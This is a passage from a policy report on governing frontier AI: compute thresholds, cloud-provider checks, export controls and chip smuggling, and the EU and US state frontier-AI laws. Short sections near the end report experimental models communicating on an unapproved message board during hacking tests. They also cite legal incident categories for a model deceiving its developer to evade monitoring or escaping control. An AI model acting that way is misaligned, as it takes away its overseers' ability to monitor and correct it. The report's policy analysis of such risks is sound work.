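4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and gave Google a confidential report.

The questions came from an unused reserve held by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. MINT Research puts the extra computing cost at under 5% and says most of the expense came from lawyers and code reviewers. But the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the hardware evidence. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small enough to fit on a single chip, and nobody published its score. The pilot shows that such a test is practical for a small model, but a frontier model would need many linked chips, which the researchers haven't tried.

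Government can also keep test questions secret. The US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency director both sets the standard for the NSA's classified benchmark and judges who meets it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres do not depend on developers' money, but several depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from officials.

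Tests by professions need the least access. A medical association could collect real patient messages, have physicians judge them, and run each new model on them before hospitals adopt it. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, shows that doctors can do this on a large scale, since 262 physicians helped write the marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. But OpenAI organised and published that test. An association that ran its own would choose the cases and could keep them private, as long as the developer did not store them. A retention rule like Anthropic's for Fable 5 would be a problem, though the association could reduce it by replacing some questions each year.

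Such a test would reveal little about a model's ability to attack a power grid, and a poor result would not stop the model's release. But within medicine, the association could choose the test, set the pass mark and advise its members not to use a model that fails. It would need the developer only to keep the tested version available and the questions confidential.

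## Can computing power be used to govern the companies that hold it?

Training a model takes so many chips that a government can influence a developer by knowing where the chips are or deciding who may buy them. No profession has this power. A medical association can fail a model on its own test, but the developer can still train the next one.

The idea took its present form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which explains why compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or a training method while the owner keeps the original, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to make and house.

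Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because sellers can refuse to deliver chips and cloud providers can cut off access to them. It is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Only a few firms can make the best chips or the machines that print them.

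Governments could use these properties to learn who is developing what, for example by requiring companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could also change how compute is allocated, either to support beneficial projects or to slow the whole field down. Proposals for enforcing rules include limiting how many chips can be networked together and preventing training runs from starting until several parties approve. Some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and the co-authors, five of whom then worked at OpenAI, disagree about which would be desirable.

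Using computing power to govern AI companies depends on the same concentration that worries the approach's supporters. At present, a rule that binds Nvidia and TSMC affects almost every frontier developer. Fifty chipmakers in fifty countries would give customers more choice, but no single government could supervise them all. If a competition authority broke up the chip layer, such rules would be less effective, so a government that relies on them has a reason to leave it concentrated.

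Officials who can cut off a reckless developer's access to computing power can also misuse that authority to punish a critic. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposal. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy, acting in advance only where the danger justifies it, reviewing controls periodically, and giving the affected companies procedural safeguards.

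### A compute threshold, worked through

A law on frontier AI needs a way to pick out a few models without testing every model in the world. The European Union and California both use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A common estimate of that amount is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights.

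A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That puts it above the EU's line of 10²⁵ and below California's line of 10²⁶.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 400-billion-parameter example | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
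| The same size, but only a tenth of it active at a time | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| A larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Many developers build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, so two models of the same size can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. The formula for estimating training compute also leaves out post-training, which the developer has to add separately.

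A training-compute threshold is easy to apply, and a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. But training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. In the EU, a model that exceeds the threshold is only presumed to pose the greatest level of risk.

### What a cloud provider can see

An outsider could check the developer's figure from the number of chips used and how long they ran, which a company renting out the chips would know. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40% of that during training, the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 million chip-days, or 20,000 H100s running for 70 days.

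Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for cloud providers in governing AI. Providers would secure the models in their data centres against theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify customers' identities and some of their claims, and enforce the rules by withholding access to chips. The paper compares them to banks, which must check who their customers are and keep records, and to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

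Suppose a start-up wants to rent those 20,000 H100s. The checks could run like this:

1. Before signing, the provider establishes the start-up's legal identity, who owns it and where it is based.
2. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the rental period. At full speed they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 70 days, so the job might cross both legal lines and needs a closer look.
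3. During the run, the provider uses technical data about the chips to judge whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, and keeps a total of the compute used.
4. The provider checks that the start-up has filed any report the law requires, and tells the regulator if it has not.
5. If the start-up has broken the rules, the provider withdraws the chips.

Most of these checks need no access to the customer's code. Providers already collect billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware, and Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to identify a large training run and estimate its size. It is not enough to show what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A customer might one day prove such things inside a sealed part of a computer, as AVERI and Google tried with a small model. The checks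 would apply only to very large customers that rent raw computing power, so they would not affect a hospital that uses a finished model through an API.

The United States began to build such a system in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The department proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

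### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Export controls brought back customer checks in November 2026. Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but for several years they could apparently rent them in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access a "path of least resistance" around the limits on shipments. Remote access supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI compute, according to an Institute for Progress report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

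The Commerce Department released an interim rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that rents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, including China and Russia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

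Under the assumptions above, 750 H100s would take five years to train the 400-billion-parameter model and a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model. That makes evasion harder, but it conflicts somewhat with the advice to leave smaller users alone. The abandoned Biden rule on chip exports would have let companies ship more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

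Exporters must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that already rent out chips to Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

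The department's legal authority is uncertain, as it was in the Fable 5 dispute. Its past advice was that export controls don't cover rented computing, and the Remote Access Security Act, which it supported, has not become law. The rule avoids this problem by treating a change in how someone uses an exported chip as a new transfer of the chip. This gives the rule a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic had, since the chips did leave the country.

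But the department also maintains that its 2023 rules had already banned this kind of renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks that claim as a surprise to the companies involved. The rule took effect before the public could comment on it. A company that had followed the department's published advice got little of the procedural protection that Sastry and colleagues recommend.

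The rule does much less than Heim and colleagues proposed. It addresses who owns the customer and requires no information about whether a model is dangerous. American developers can rent as many chips as before. The United States thus uses compute to restrict foreign companies but places no comparable control on the domestic companies that hold most of the world's compute.

### Licensed sales and smuggled chips

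The United States first restricted direct sales of chips to China in October 2022 and extended the limits to weaker chips a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce four months later and formally withdrew in November 2026. The withdrawal also removed a control on exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That control would have required a licence for every destination unless an exception applied, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

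In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) accordingly changed the policy on licences for these exports from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

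Officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, partly because Chinese officials had told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special cases, such as university research. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

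Smugglers have delivered more AI compute to China than licensed exporters have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is much better supported than the high end.

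Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. A gap of more than $3 billion is hard to ignore, although two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines, and Huang said no single company could stop the smuggling.

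These figures qualify the claim that compute is easy to detect and withhold. A data centre with 20,000 chips is hard to hide, but the individual crates of servers that could fill one are not. The four properties apply best to chips in large clusters whose owners cooperate.

### Can Nvidia tell where its chips are?

One response is to track where the chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that emerging cloud providers ("neoclouds") outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips and locates them using server data and communication delays.

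A server whose location is known can limit where a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal. The method fails if another machine near the server can answer in the chip's place, so each chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy.

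Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It would not reveal who is using the chip over the internet, so location checks do little about rented computing unless someone also checks the customers.

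Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips carry a mechanism to guard against diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

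The bill gives officials a lot of discretion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the version a House committee passed in March would accept several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspectors who arrive on schedule will find whatever the owner wants them to find, and that the department would have a year to act. The objection is sound, though the department could choose surprise inspections on its own initiative.

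Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that lawmakers have cleared this bill and two others for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rule proposed in 2024 | Make US clouds identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind it |
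| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips | Passed the House in January 2026, not law |
| November 2026 remote access rule | Require a licence for data centres that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies | In force |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access | Cleared for the defence bill, not law |
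| Chip Security Act | Require location or inventory checks on exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill, not law |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines, then impose US controls abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not law |

The Overwatch bill could settle the doubt about the department's power over rented chips. Another gap may need attention, because the November rule concerns hardware that has left the United States and so does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

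### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The controls have kept compute scarce in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's access at about an eighth of the world total, including smuggled and rented chips. Domestic production cannot fill the gap soon. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, quotes an Institute for Progress forecast that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The Institute for Progress infers that American sales would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's chips, since Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make.

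These numbers need some caution because two of the estimates conflict. Epoch AI's middle estimate implies that China already had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, but the German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress expects China to have 1.7 million at the end of 2026. Another reason for caution is that the institute argues for tight controls, although its view that Huawei is far behind is consistent with the large orders Chinese companies have placed abroad.

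The same article reports that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. If that lasts, it would be the clearest sign yet that the controls slow frontier development.

But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and suggests that the shortage encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have since published. Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. This does not prove that the controls caused either change, because Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Chinese open-weight models also trail the leading closed ones by only some months, a much smaller gap than one might expect from an eightfold difference in compute. This is partly because rivals can learn from published methods and from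 one another's models.

### How a developer could stay under the line

Those efficiency gains also weaken fixed thresholds. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. The example model took 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but in a little over two years an equally capable model would need less than the EU's threshold. The leading developers would use the same methods with more chips, so the threshold would still cover frontier models, but it would miss a growing number of models as capable as those it once covered. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more small developers. Some specialised models, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous even if they use too little compute for any reasonable threshold to cover them.

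A developer could also split a run among cloud providers. If five providers each handled a fifth of the example run, each would perform 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under 10²⁵. Prime Intellect's pool of contributed chips already splits work in a similar way. Splitting slows training because the chips constantly exchange data, and links between distant data centres are slower than links inside one. Regulators can address splitting by adding the parts together, which requires providers to report to a common body. The November rule is meant to do this for data centres that share a workload, but one provider may not know what its customer is doing at another.

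A more basic problem is that a model can give better answers without further training, by writing out long chains of reasoning or making many attempts at run time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may take only 10²⁴ in one that works longer on each answer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one accounts for this.

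A regulator also could not simply set a second threshold for running models. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes ten million tokens of reasoning about one hard problem, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, a six-millionth of what its training took. A dangerous request of that size would not stand out from ordinary ones. To find it, someone would have to look at what the user is asking, which invades privacy much more than counting chips does.

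### What could work while a model is running

Ansari sorts twenty measures for governing models at run time into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each is. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. This is plausible, since providers already count tokens, screen requests and close accounts for their own reasons. But the rating "currently deployable" means only that the technology exists, not that the measure would give a regulator reliable evidence or withstand someone determined to defeat it.

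The measures are much less effective against an adversary. They still work if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Further training can remove safeguards built into a model, though controls on the surrounding platform, such as account checks, may survive.

The count of fifteen is best read as approximate, because the ratings involve judgment and the two raters did not always agree. Ansari rated all twenty measures, and a second person rated seven of them. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. The second rater considered one of those two, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, less ready than Ansari did. The agreement score was 0.74 by the study's chosen method and 0.53 by a simpler one.

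The ratings cover models that large commercial providers run for their customers, not open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run them without any cloud provider knowing who they are, and a compressed version may not need a data centre. A compute rule can require tests or safeguards while such a model is being trained. After release, it can slow large-scale use, since serving millions of people still takes many chips, but it will not stop a small group from running the model on a few machines.

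Compute governance is most effective when a company that wants to stay within the law is training a very large model. This use is narrow, but it covers most of today's frontier developers, and no other part of the upstream layer gives outsiders as much influence.

### When the cloud provider is also the developer

Cloud providers can have a financial reason to protect the customers they would have to check. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so cutting off a large Anthropic training run would reduce both their cloud revenue and the value of their investment. A bank has no such reason to protect a money launderer who competes with it or pays it little. Google also trains its own frontier models, and a duty to check customers would give it a legal reason to ask its competitors how much compute they use and when.

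The largest developers often have no outside provider to report on them. By the estimates given earlier, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about half the compute of the five leading developers in December 2025, and all three belong to groups with large data centres of their own. Heim and colleagues recognise this and say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. But the company would then be keeping records on itself, without the independent check that made the idea attractive.

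Regulators could reduce these conflicts. Cloud providers could send records straight to a public body without showing them to their own AI staff. Inspectors could compare a company's reports with its electricity use and Nvidia's delivery records, and a government official, rather than the provider, could decide when to stop a run. Heim and colleagues expect only limited effects on competition because the duties would apply to very large jobs. That may be true of compliance costs, but cloud providers compete with their customers on those very large jobs.

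With these changes, cloud providers would supply evidence to a regulator and carry out its orders, but would make few judgments of their own. This seems the right role for them, though it makes the scheme only as independent as the public body in charge.

### Which governments would gain

A working system would mainly strengthen the states where companies design chips, make them and build the machines that print them. The United States has the most power because its rules apply to American technology in other countries. As introduced in April 2026, the Match Act gave allies 150 days to adopt similar limits on chipmaking machines or face American controls on their companies' products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The current version begins with negotiations, and companies such as ASML would need American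 permission to service restricted machines they have already sold. Although the Netherlands hosts the only maker of EUV machines, it would still have to negotiate over how to use that position.

Countries that only buy chips have less say. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials consider likely smuggling routes. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if their suppliers report each month. A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence that Amazon's data centre in Malaysia does not need. SemiAnalysis argued in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that the Biden rule also favoured large American companies, namely Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Both rules show how export controls can increase the concentration that makes them effective.

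Within the United States a few officials hold the power, which makes it easy to use but also lets well-connected companies lobby them not to use it. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, but the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, more than three weeks after the newspaper reported that US officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang had resigned over the scandal on 12 November, but Nvidia's board had reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump lobbied it directly.

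Hospitals, insurers and professional bodies gain very little from these measures. None of the American measures gives them a right to see the records or request an investigation, and some institutions are left worse off. For example, if a hospital in São Paulo wants to run an open-weight model on its own advanced chips, its supplier may need a licence from Washington, whereas an American company's data centre in Brazil can rent it the same chips. The hospital could then stay independent of the model's developer only by depending on an American cloud company or on the American government's approval.

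Downstream institutions would benefit more if governments used their control over compute differently. A government that licenses large clusters could publish who runs them, or require their owners to reserve some capacity for hospitals and universities that want to test models. Sastry and colleagues include this kind of redistribution among their options for allocating compute. Control over chips could support these measures as well as it supports an export ban, but a legislature would have to be willing to adopt them.

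## What do laws on frontier developers require, and do they reach production?

Legislatures have so far asked frontier developers mainly for information. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that apply to companies training the most capable models, regardless of what their customers want. The three states require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU also sets duties itself, and its regulator can demand that a company withdraw a model.

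| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Safety framework | Companies that sign the code of practice send one to the regulator | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
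| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Information for downstream firms | Technical documentation | Public model report | Public model report | Public model report |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
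| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general and the state emergency agency |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording. They address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,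 or escaping the control of its developer or user. A patient's death after a triage tool misses an overdose would not meet this definition.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

State laws mainly require large developers to write a frontier AI framework describing how they test for catastrophic risk, which danger thresholds they use, how they protect unreleased weights and how they decide to release a model. The laws don't set danger thresholds themselves, but the attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. This makes promises like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework enforceable.

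This also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague wording also helps the developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Only the attorney general can sue under this part of California's law, so neither the watchdog nor a customer could ask a judge who was right.

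State fines are small. A $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A company can commit several violations, and a public lawsuit may cost it more than the fine, but the EU's limit is much higher, at €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover. The states' main penalty clauses also cover only large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

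Legislators had considered stricter versions but removed some provisions to meet opponents' concerns. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists these provisions, which include independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, and public disclosure of risk assessments for models used inside companies.

New York similarly weakened its law. The first version prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*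 (2026) quotes her complaint that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version drops the prohibition and cuts the fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

Illinois then adopted the audit that California had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit is a real check on whether a developer follows its own safety rules, but it does not test whether those rules are good enough.

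### Which duties reach training?

| Duty | Where | Stage it touches | Does it go beyond disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce large-scale risks | EU | Training and release | Yes |
| Protect the weights | EU; in the states, through the framework | Training, internal use and release | Yes |
| Follow a safety framework | Three states | Internal use and release | Yes, by the company's own standards |
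| Publish a report on each new model | Three states | Release | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | Three states | Internal use | No |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Internal use and release | No |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois | Internal use and release | No, but it exposes broken promises |
| Register with the state | New York, Illinois | Training, internal use and release | No |
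| Document the model for firms that build on it | EU | Release | No |

The EU's duties apply at an earlier stage of development than those in other laws. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole, its provider must evaluate the model, protect it against theft, and reduce such risks, including those that arise from its development. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the same duties.

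The European Commission can do its own evaluation of a model, require the provider to reduce the model's risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power. However, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul is considering an emergency shut-off requirement for advanced models.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use these powers. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the EU agreed in 2026 mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as software for emergency patient triage, and left the core duties for models in place.

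The EU's law is stronger than California's, but the public can learn less from it. EU disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A medical association that wants to read about a model's dangers may therefore find more in the developer's California report.

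No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has registered by filing a statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lists a ground for refusing one. A company that doesn't file risks a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York has opened its registration portal and expects large developers to register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

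The ownership rules could have revealed more about concentration. A private developer must name everyone who holds at least 5% of it, but a listed developer must name only holders of 50% or more. Anthropic went public in November, so its statement doesn't have to mention Amazon's or Google's stake. Securities filings may show such stakes, but the AI regulator will not collect that information.

### Models that never leave the company

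Downstream institutions have influence only when someone outside the company that made a model uses it. If a developer uses a model only internally, to write code and run experiments, the developer has no customers to lose or contracts to honour over that model, and professional bodies have no members whose work with it they can inspect. Yet the model may affect every later product, because it helps to build them.

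The state laws treat internal use separately from release. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report while only its employees use the model. The developer's framework must still cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments they make of those risks, normally every three months. New York currently requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

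These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but they are confidential and exempt from public records laws, so hospitals and insurers can't read them. The states have good reason to keep some details secret, such as weaknesses that would help a thief. But they could publish how many assessments each company submitted and whether any found a serious problem.

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. An explanatory passage in the Act also exempts purely internal use if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an AI research assistant qualifies, and a regulator could reply that the company's products now depend on it. The Commission should at least know that the largest models exist, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning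 that a model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold.

Employees are the main witnesses because there are no outside users to complain. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees' job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. California's legislators removed contractors from this protection. The final New York law has no such rule.

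### Would the Hugging Face break-in count as an incident?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the states' reporting rules, because it involved experimental OpenAI models that no customer had bought. The three laws list four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
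2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the first three kinds probably don't apply. The fourth might, because the models communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved while it was testing their hacking skills. Lawyers could argue about whether this was deception, whether the test was designed to provoke it and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe. An incident in which AI agents attacked another company should be easier to classify.

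The state laws have a clearer gap on theft. If a criminal copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to file an incident report until someone was hurt. California's legislators had narrowed several categories of incident to events that cause harm, which spares companies from reporting trivial events. But the theft of a frontier model is serious, and an early report would give other companies and governments time to prepare. The EU's code of practice asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen weights, within five days.

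A hospital can file a report, since all three states let any member of the public report a critical incident. But officials have to review the developers' reports and may ignore the rest. The laws also give the hospital no right to sue over a violation.

### What the firm that builds the triage tool can learn

Of the four laws, only the EU Act has an information duty written for firms that build on someone else's model. The model's provider must give these firms documentation that lets them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use rules, how it connects to other software, its maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers that signed the code of practice also promise to answer further requests for necessary information, normally within 14 days. Some open-weight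 models are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk.

This would help the maker of the triage tool check, for example, whether the acceptable-use rules allow medical triage and whether a long patient record fits into one request. But the maker has no right to see the training data itself, the weights or the detailed safety evaluations that go to the AI Office, and the provider can withhold trade secrets. The duty also does not require the provider to give a fixed period of notice before it retires a version, changes a filter or raises a price. The maker would still have to test each new version itself.

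Model providers give the documentation to firms that integrate the model into a system, so the hospital does not receive it directly. The hospital can ask for a copy in its contract with the software firm, if the provider's confidentiality terms allow that. A more useful rule would require model providers to announce changes in advance and say which kinds of request each change affects, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

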